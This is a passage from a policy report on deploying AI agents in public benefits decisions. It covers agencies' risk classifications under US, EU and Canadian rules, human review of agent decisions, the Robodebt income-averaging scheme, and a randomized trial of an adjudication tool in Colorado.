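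The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may have been a sensible correction, because a general office assistant does not necessarily make decisions about individuals. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, and Commerce had posted no update.

Even a completed inventory contains only what an agency reports about itself. NASA said its one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the agency was still developing monitoring procedures and had not finished the independent review.

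Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, of which it has more than 50 at various stages. Some of the other changes are harder to defend:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously published.
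- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a license plate tool as a pilot, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress."
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact but said an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the tool could contribute to someone being unable to travel.

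ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score," which it had used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Retiring the score does not correct past decisions that relied on a wrong rating.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had marked only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, published before the deadline. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. HHS had put four uses in the equivalent categories a year earlier, but none of them was now marked high-impact.

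One of the four is an AI agent that extracts details from border officials' free-text notices about parents separated from their children. HHS said the agent had a narrow task and that its output was not a principal basis for decisions. This is plausible if staff also read the notices, but less so if they rely on the extracted details instead.

In 2024 HHS had also listed a tool that recommended which reports about children's safety staff should deal with first. The later inventory has a very similar entry that mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, the lower classification may be justified, but the description alone does not establish that the ranking has stopped. Ranking matters because a report placed last may wait a long time. HHS also planned to have generative AI do "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, and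 did not list this as even presumed high-impact.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from the purpose of a system. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list also covers certain risk assessments and application reviews in migration and asylum, and tools that help police assess evidence or a person's risk of offending.

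A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether it qualifies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplifies registration for these systems but still requires it. The provider must also document its reasons beforehand, and national authorities can ask to see them.

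This exemption is narrower than the American one because it never applies to listed systems that profile people. An agent that evaluates a claimant's finances or reliability is probably profiling that person, even if an official makes the final decision. But the Act has the same gap as OMB's definition of AI, since its preamble also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules.

Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most high-risk systems on the list. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people may face and how officials will oversee the system. They must also plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the national supervisory authority of the results, but do not need its approval.

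The 2026 amendments let a public body reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and they require the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire. This should reduce repeated work, but it could also encourage public bodies to write a general privacy document that barely considers what happens to a family if the agent wrongly stops its housing benefit.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation took effect on July 27 and postponed them. The new date for the listed uses is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these uses include migration and access to essential services, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds law enforcement.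 The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late.

High-risk systems that public authorities already use have longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules apply earlier if a system's design changes significantly after the new start date. AI in the EU's large shared databases, which mainly support border control and policing, has until the end of 2030 to comply if it was in service before August 2027.

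A benefits office that launches an agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these rules apply. It might lose that extra time if its supplier replaces the underlying model, since that could count as a significant change in design. Until the rules apply, people must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and national law.

### Canada's four impact levels

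Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and it expressly includes rules-based systems. It would therefore cover both an agent that only recommends an outcome and a calculator like Robodebt's. The directive does not draw a single line between high-impact AI and everything else.

A federal department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with minor, brief and reversible effects, and Level IV covers those with very serious, irreversible effects. Software may make decisions alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Requirements for outside review and senior approval also increase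 with the level.

The directive's scoring method deducts 15% from a system's raw score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. Scores from 26% to 50% of the maximum put a system at Level II, and scores from 51% to 75% put it at Level III. With the deduction, a system that scores 55% would fall from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need an official to make the final decision. This rewards good preparation, but it also means that a department's answers about its own precautions can remove the requirement for an official's decision, which is one of the most important safeguards.

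### Should every use have the same safeguards?

Martin and colleagues object to rules that require the same safeguards for any AI that crosses a threshold. They were responding to the Biden administration's draft, but M-25-21 has the same structure. Their example is unemployment insurance, where AI can do anything from converting a scanned form into text to deciding a claim alone. If claimants could opt out of software that checks for blank answers, the agency would have to run a second, manual process, and everyone might wait longer. A public consultation makes sense before software starts deciding claims, but not before an official gets a better document search tool.

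They base this argument on the balancing test in *Mathews*. Delay also harms people. Before the pandemic, states made 97% of first unemployment payments on time, but that share fell below 60% when claims surged. Martin and colleagues would apply more scrutiny the more the AI does on its own. They would also have officials regularly check a random sample of its output, especially where the AI has more influence on the result.

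The objection is convincing for simple tools but harder to apply to an agent, which may read the warehouse worker's letter, translate it, question the employer, check for errors and draft the decision. These tasks cover most of the range that Martin and colleagues describe. An agency should set the safeguards according to the most consequential thing the agent can do, or restrict it to tasks that need fewer safeguards.

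A more serious problem is that agencies judge the risk of their own AI tools. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly, even though it can strongly influence the outcome. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* says, by contrast, that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard and that this was holding back AI in hiring.

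Both can be right, since an agency may be too cautious about one tool and too relaxed about another. The inventories show that agencies can lower a use's classification and publish little or no explanation, which makes it hard to tell an honest correction from an evasion. They do not prove that agencies generally downgrade uses to avoid work.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) is a clearer example. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA (2026) announced in July that it was expanding the work to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud. The agency's AI inventory did not list the pilot. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers told the SBA's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.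 The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes federal loans and fraud detection.

More risk levels would not solve this problem on their own, because managers who can argue that a tool falls below one threshold can do the same with four. If safeguards vary with risk, someone outside the office that wants the tool needs to check the tool's risk classification before deployment. At the SBA, the inspector general's objection became public eight months after the agency signed the contract.

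## Dividing the work between the agent and officials

Before an agency deploys an AI agent, it has to decide which steps to hand over. An agent handling the warehouse worker's claim might only collect the facts, or it might also draft a decision for an official to approve. The agency could let the agent approve claims alone but have officials decide every refusal. Or the agent could decide every claim, with officials seeing a case only if someone appealed.

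### Collecting facts and drafting decisions

If the agent only collects facts, it fetches the worker's wage records, asks the college about enrollment and assembles a file. The official decides from the file without a recommendation, and can explain the decision afterward. The weakness is that the agent chooses what goes into the file, so the official needs a list of every source the agent searched, including those where it found nothing, and a way to request more information.

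This arrangement may save less time than agencies expect. Ho and colleagues report that the average decision time rose in Connecticut after the state introduced its SNAP renewal bot, and that a bot in Georgia had similar effects. Officials thought too little training had led staff to distrust the software and repeat its work. Some workers believed the bot's notes came from a colleague who was shirking. Decision time also depends on how quickly claimants reply, so it is only a rough measure of what staff got done.

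An agent that drafts the decision saves more work, and its letter may be clearer than the agency's usual one. But the official then checks an answer instead of working one out. Nevada says referees using its appeals tool review the recommendations they disagree with and investigate discrepancies. This does little to catch a wrong recommendation that looks right. A former deputy director at the Labor Department found it "a little bit concerning" that a referee might only have to check a box while under pressure to clear a backlog. An agency can ask officials to record a provisional view before they open the draft, but this loses much of the time saved.

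### Letting the agent approve but not refuse

Wisconsin's approve-only model lifted 169,257 holds on unemployment claims between December 2020 and June 2021. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that these were 22.5% of all holds removed in that period.

There is a good case for letting an agent approve claims but not refuse them. Someone who receives everything they asked for has nothing to contest, so they lose no protection if no official reviews the claim. Eligible people get their money sooner, and officials can spend their time on the claims where a mistake would leave a household without income. Wrong approvals are also easier to correct than wrong refusals. The agency can find a wrong payment in its own accounts, but an eligible person who accepts a wrong refusal may disappear from its records.

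The arrangement can still harm claimants. If the agent wrongly approves a claim, the state may demand the money back months later from someone who has already spent it. Fraud is also a risk. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, about $100 billion, were fraudulent. If the agent can pay claims without an official's approval, people may submit slightly different claims until one succeeds. The agency should therefore cap what the agent can pay alone and have officials check a random sample of its approvals.

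Officials who know how the agent sorts claims may treat a referral as evidence against the claimant. Wisconsin's score, for example, indicated whether a claim deserved approval or should go to staff "for possible rejection." The agency can weaken this effect by withholding the score from officials and sending them some claims that the agent would have approved. Those extra claims also help measure the agent's accuracy.

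Delay can hurt people too. If the agent approves simple claims in a day and everyone else waits two months for an official, the agent has in effect decided who waits. People with several employers, cash income or documents in another language are likely to be in the slower group. The agency needs a deadline for the claims sent to officials and should monitor whose claims they are.

The agency must also define "approve" carefully. Suppose a worker is entitled to $240 a week and the agent awards $180. The agency would count this as an approval in its statistics, even though the worker loses $60 a week. The agent should be able to award only the full amount claimed or the most that the rules allow, and should send anything less to an official. Claims that an employer disputes should also go to an official, because approving one means rejecting the employer's account.

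With these limits, an approve-only arrangement is the easiest way to justify letting an agent act alone on routine benefit claims. It is less suited to decisions about whether someone can be trusted, because wrongly clearing a dangerous person can harm others.

### Letting the agent decide everything

An agent that also issues refusals would be faster still and might apply the rules more consistently than a large office. It might also be more accurate, since officials often make mistakes in SNAP denials. But when the agent wrongly refuses someone, the right to appeal helps only if that person uses it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) notes that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles Superior Court. Benefit claimants may respond more often, but an agency should find out how often they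 appeal before it makes appeals the main safeguard.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of judgment involved. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on ranking people for homelessness services. The models' rankings had little or negative correlation with official scoring systems, and predicted who received services less well than those systems did. Models have improved greatly since then, and caseworkers' choices are not always right. But a more capable model still needs instructions on which local priorities to apply.

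*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that a human must make the judgment in all but the most trivial or routine cases, even if full automation would be accurate. It acknowledges that no top court appears to have settled the point. It appeals to "role-reversibility," the idea that anyone who judges others should be subject to the same kind of judgment. An agent, unlike an official, can never lose a job and need unemployment benefits. The chapter also imagines a state that pays disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree to let software end their benefits with no appeal. It objects that poor people should not have to sell their right to be heard.

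This argument is stronger for refusals that require judgment than for those that depend on one undisputed fact. If a claimant agrees that they had no earnings in the qualifying period, an official has little to weigh. The claimant should still be able to reach an official easily, because the agent may have misunderstood what they agreed to.

### What US law reserves for civil servants

Federal law limits which of these arrangements states can use for unemployment insurance and SNAP, because it requires merit staff to do certain work. Merit staff are civil servants whom the state hires and promotes for their ability and protects from political pressure. Congress added the requirement to the Social Security Act in 1939, after reports of weeks-long delays in payments and concern that states were giving jobs to political supporters.

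In unemployment insurance, merit staff must do the work that is "inherently governmental," a term from federal contracting policy for tasks so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. In January 2021 the Labor Department listed four:

- advising a claimant about their eligibility
- analyzing the facts in order to decide eligibility
- making the decision
- directly supervising the people who do these things.

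Read literally, the list rules out even an agent that analyzes the warehouse worker's case for an official. The department also said automated systems may not determine fraud or overpayments, probably in response to failures like Michigan's MiDAS.

However, the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let software decide certain issues from a claimant's answers alone, such as whether the person is looking for work. It requires an adjudicator to step in unless the facts "lead to only one conclusion." That rule might allow an agent to refuse someone who says they have stopped looking for work. It would not allow an agent to decide the warehouse worker's claim, because the worker's certificate program may or may not count as approved training. The agent would also have to recognize that this question is open, and it will fail to do so if it decides without a necessary fact.

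The SNAP rules are no clearer. The law requires merit "personnel" to certify households, and the regulations allow only merit staff to conduct the interviews or certify applicants. A study for the Food and Nutrition Service concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation does not use the words "final decision." Ho and colleagues point out a possible loophole, that the requirement does not apply to software because software is not personnel. The service's February 2025 guidance on advanced automation says little about merit staffing and relies instead on a rule requiring states to report major changes.

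The loophole would let a state use a contractor's agent to certify a household, even though the contractor's employees could not do so. It would also undermine the law's purpose of keeping politics out of benefits. An agent cannot be threatened with dismissal, but a political appointee who can edit its instructions could change thousands of decisions overnight, and no caseworker would be able to refuse.

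A strict reading has drawbacks too, because it could forbid tools that help understaffed offices pay people on time. It would also cast doubt on the approve-only arrangement, since an approval is an eligibility decision. Wisconsin's auditors recommended asking the Labor Department for written assurance that the state's model complied. Other states would be wise to get similar assurance before they deploy an agent.

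### How people use an algorithm's advice

Most agencies promise that an official will make the decision. As the court recognized in the SCHUFA judgment, this promise means little if people nearly always follow the software. Several experiments have measured how people use the software's advice.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles that help people obtain benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of them were correct, depending on the participant.

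The control group averaged 49%. Caseworkers who saw suggestions averaged 70%, and even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the questions where at least some people saw one. The control group scored 38% on those questions. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions in this comparison were easy. A wrong suggestion could therefore mislead people who would probably have answered correctly alone.

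The caseworkers also could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They also rejected good advice, and on hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

Worledge and colleagues had more encouraging results. They asked 66 law students to review debt collection cases in which the creditor wanted the court to rule without hearing from the debtor. The students had to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Half of the reviews came from students who worked alone, and half from students with an AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted evidence from the case file. The software dropped any quotation it could not find in the original documents.

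Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, although they accepted some that students working alone had avoided. In six reviews where the evidence of who owned the debt was defective, both groups caught only half of the problems. With so few of these reviews, it is hard to say how well the assistant helps people find rare but serious defects.

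The two experiments differ in several ways, but how easily people could check the AI's output probably matters a great deal. A law student could click on a quoted payment date and check it in seconds. The caseworkers saw an answer without a source, and the researchers had asked them not to use outside tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI suggestions fail when checking them takes more effort than answering the question, and that even a wrong suggestion can replace careful reasoning. An agency should therefore have the agent link each factual claim to the document that supports it. The official still needs the list of searches, because links do not show what the agent failed to collect.

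Officials must also be able to leave a question open. In the warehouse worker's case, the right response may be to call the college before anyone decides. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice sharply reduced people's willingness to suspend judgment, whether or not they had money at stake. A review screen that offers only "approve" and "deny" would make officials even less likely to do so.

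### When advice changes something else

Officials may respond to an algorithm in unplanned ways. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered person would be out of work, so that caseworkers could give more help to those at risk of long unemployment. The experiment covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers between October 2013 and February 2014. After recording their own predictions, caseworkers each saw the algorithm's predictions for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

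The caseworkers gave more attention to the people who seemed to need it least. When the algorithm predicted that job seekers would be unemployed only briefly, caseworkers were more likely to hold a second meeting with them within a month, and these job seekers left unemployment faster. The predictions had little effect on sanctions, training programs or the number of job applications that caseworkers required.

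Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If the algorithm predicted a quick return to work and the person was still unemployed months later, a supervisor might conclude that the caseworker had not tried hard enough. Without the algorithm, caseworkers did not give extra meetings to people they expected to find work quickly, so a general preference for easy cases is a less likely explanation. The blame theory fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

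The algorithm also predicted very poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own predictions. Advice can therefore redirect an office's effort even when it contains almost no useful information. The algorithm was a statistical model from more than a decade ago, so its accuracy is not evidence of how accurate current agents are, but the pressure on caseworkers is still relevant.

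In a benefits office, an official who approves a claim against the agent's advice may be held responsible if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, while one who follows the advice can blame the agent. Arni and Körtner cite research on bail decisions in which judges followed recommendations because doing so protected them from blame. A manager who wants independent review must therefore treat a reasonable decision that proves wrong no more harshly when the official overrode the agent than when the official agreed with it.

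A second AI agent may catch the first agent's errors cheaply, but agencies that use one to avoid these human problems still need an official's review. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of earlier findings also removed some helpful corrections. The second agent should examine the evidence before it receives the first agent's conclusion.

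### Can human review make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green (2021), who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee them. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the requirement makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools and lets agencies and vendors blame the official when something goes wrong. Green adds in Noor Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have many cases and little time.

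Green would make the agency responsible before any official uses the tool. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval.

People do sometimes catch errors. Green notes contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff were less likely to follow risk scores that a software fault had made wrong. The law students in Los Angeles also caught most of their assistant's mistakes. These findings weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not show that a particular benefits office can.

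The stronger reply rests on dignity, as did Mashaw's objection to the *Mathews* test. Even if an official's review prevents no errors, the official can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit any field on a form and can take responsibility for the result. If an agency accepted Green's doubts and simply removed its officials, claimants would still face the flawed tool and have no official to persuade.

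But this reply does not justify a review in which the official reads a summary for two minutes and never speaks to the claimant, since that provides neither accuracy nor a real hearing. Green's argument is therefore convincing against any agency that relies on human review without evidence that it works, though it is a much weaker reason to do without officials.

### How many reviewers an agency needs

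Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 denials a month and an official spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take about 3,300 hours, so if each reviewer works 160 hours a month, the agency needs 21 reviewers. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 333 hours, slightly more than two reviewers can complete.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the average time available for each case. If *n* reviewers each work *h* hours a month and share *c* cases, they have 60*nh* / *c* minutes per case. An agency that budgets for two reviewers has limited them to about two minutes a case, even if its policy requires careful review. A court or journalist who knows the staffing and caseload can work this out without access to the software.

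Twenty minutes is a reasonable figure. The research assistants who checked debt cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes on average and did not have to contact anyone. But some denials need less time. If 6,000 of the 10,000 depended on a single undisputed record and took five minutes each, while the others still took 20, the agency would need between 11 and 12 reviewers.

Few agencies have staff to spare. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable," but he was speaking of AI tasks in general and did not mention benefit denials. According to Will, Rojas wanted agents to do the work "and then report back to us." He would allow this only in an agency with strong risk management and secure, continuously monitored networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in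 the loop.

Rojas's conditions suit network security, where monitoring can reveal an intrusion, but monitoring would not reveal that an agent had misunderstood a resignation letter. A staff shortage does not make unreviewed denials any safer, so an agency that lacks the staff to review the denials its agent proposes can have the agent propose fewer of them or limit it to approvals.

### Signs that review has become a formality

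An agency, auditor or court can look for several warning signs:

- Officials almost never override the agent.
- Reviews are very short, and long files take no longer than short ones.
- Officials see only the agent's summary, or rarely open the documents behind it.
- Agreement takes one click, while an override needs a written justification or a supervisor's permission.
- Officials cannot send a case back for more evidence.

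None of these is conclusive alone, and override rates are especially easy to misread. If the agent is wrong in a share *e* of its proposed denials and officials catch a share *q* of those errors, they would correctly override *e* × *q* of the proposals. Officials who catch 60% of errors would correctly override 18% of proposals if 30% were wrong, but only 1.2% if 2% were wrong. An override rate near zero is therefore alarming only if the agency knows from an independent check that the agent's error rate is higher.

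A high override rate can also mislead. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. An official who rejects 30% of recommendations at random would look independent in the agency's statistics. The agency should compare how often officials reject wrong recommendations with how often they reject correct ones.

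Human review can become a formality even without AI. Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes checking a debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves roughly four seconds a page. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects serious enough to block judgment. If an agent drafted decisions for an office under this much pressure, there would be almost no human check on its errors.

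## Testing the agent before it handles live cases

If hurried officials miss many of an agent's mistakes, the agency has to find those mistakes before the agent handles real claims. Most software tests measure how often the software produces the result its designers wanted. Software can score perfectly on these tests while following an unlawful rule, so testing should begin with the law, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows.

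### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

The Australian government used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. People on jobseeker and student benefits reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency, and by law each payment depended on their income in that fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, usually for a whole year.

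Centrelink had compared the two sets of figures since 2001. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), two lawyers who challenged the scheme, explain in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that before Robodebt, a mismatch led to an inquiry. Staff contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer or bank for the fortnightly figures. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt could raise 20,000 potential debts a week because it dropped most of the inquiry. The system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figures. If the person did not reply with enough evidence, the software assumed that they had earned the tax office's total in equal amounts each fortnight.

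Suppose someone earns $1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13. While out of work, they claim a benefit that pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. They have no income, so they correctly receive the full $500. The tax office has only their total income for the year, $15,600, which the software averages to $600 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be due only $250, so the software calculates an overpayment of $250 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills the person $3,250, although they owe nothing.

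The alleged debt is the sum of *B*(*y*) − *B*(*m*) over all the fortnights in which the person received benefit, where *B* is the benefit due at a given income, *y* is the income the person declared for that fortnight and *m* is their average fortnightly income. The method is reliable only if income is the same every fortnight. It can also miss real debts. If the person had hidden $1,200 of wages in one fortnight, the true overpayment would be the full $500, but averaging would find only $250.

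The software's arithmetic is correct throughout. A test that compared its output with its specification would have passed it.

The people Robodebt targeted are the least likely to have a steady income. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student can therefore work full time and live on a student benefit within the same tax year.

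### Making people disprove the debt

That inquiry, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the burden of proof moved to the individual. The department asked people to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

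Many people never saw a letter because they had moved. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but saw no warning that the software would then average it. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that in the first version of the scheme about 72% of debts included a 10% penalty, often because the person had not "engaged." The government took tax refunds and hired debt collectors. When people asked for a review, staff often told them to find their payslips first, and only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review.

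The department could have predicted much of this. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact, so it could expect to raise most debts by default. It launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. Nobody had yet tested the web pages on users, and the department planned to do that in 2017. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

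### Warnings, and two test cases

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers said that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

Once the scheme was running, people who appealed to a tribunal often won. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging. The government neither followed them nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. In April 2017 the national Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed after a pause. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one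 official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during preparation of the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Two women then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 over a debt of $3,725. Centrelink cut the debt to $603 within a week. It later recalculated the debt without averaging and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that the court therefore had nothing left to decide.

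Deanna Amato sued that June. She had worked full time until February of the year in question, then became a student with casual work. Averaging overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights when she received a student benefit, and produced a debt of $3,215. Centrelink had written to an old address, so she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund. After she sued, Centrelink obtained her payslips and found it had overpaid her by $1.48. Later records showed it had underpaid her by just over $480.

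In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. It also agreed that the decision-maker had no evidence for the assumption that her earnings were even, and that her own income declarations contradicted it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that fills a gap in the evidence with a guess.

### What the scheme cost

The class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, covered everyone else. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In June 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $112 million. He described "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

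The royal commission then made thousands of internal documents public, and two members of the class action used them to try to reopen the settlement. On June 23, 2026, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. Someone who repaid more than they owed can take $1,750 without further evidence, or ask for an individual assessment and possibly receive more. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

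The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. This figure is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money that nobody ever owed. The settlements alone total up to $660.5 million.

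### Checking an agent against the law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. The commission also wanted the proposal to say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed and agrees with that advice. For automated decisions, it wanted agencies to explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

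An expert who read Robodebt's rules would have found the averaging quickly, but an AI agent may have no such rule to find. Given an annual total and no payslips, it might ask for more evidence in one case and divide the total by 26 in the next. Lawyers therefore have to examine what the agent does as well as its written instructions.

The agency can test the agent on invented cases that have a known legal answer. One could be the worker with 13 fortnights of wages. A second version of the file could contain only the annual total, in which case the agent should ask for more evidence. In a third, the agency's letter could come back undelivered, to check whether the agent treats silence as an admission. An agent that raises a debt in any of the three has failed, however accurate it is on average. The agency needs cases like these for every condition in the law.

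Good legal advice does not help if managers can leave it out, as they did in 2015. Someone who is not responsible for delivering the expected savings should have the power to stop the launch.

### The Colorado trial

Once an agency knows that its agent applies the right rule, it has to find out whether the agent improves the work. The best evidence on how to do this comes from a randomized trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance program. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran the trial with the state and the US Labor Department and describe it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

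The tool helped adjudicators write fact-finding questions but did not recommend whether to pay a claim. Many adjudicators usually copied and adapted such questions from their own spreadsheets. In the trial, one AI model read the claim and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker had slept on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics or typed instructions, and a second model drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

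Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four of them, two with the AI tool and two without. The researchers randomly chose who started with the tool, and everyone then switched each week. Switching let the researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, which helped because adjudicators differ a great deal. The trial produced 788 drafts.

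The software measured how long each draft took. To judge quality, six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. They did not know whether a person, the AI or both had written each draft.

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds less | – | 0.8 |
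| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.002 |
| Claims with a follow-up | 87% | 87% | – |
| Reviewers' preference (750 comparisons) | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.37 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. By that measure, only the increase in the number of questions is convincing, and a longer questionnaire is not necessarily better for the claimant who has to answer it.

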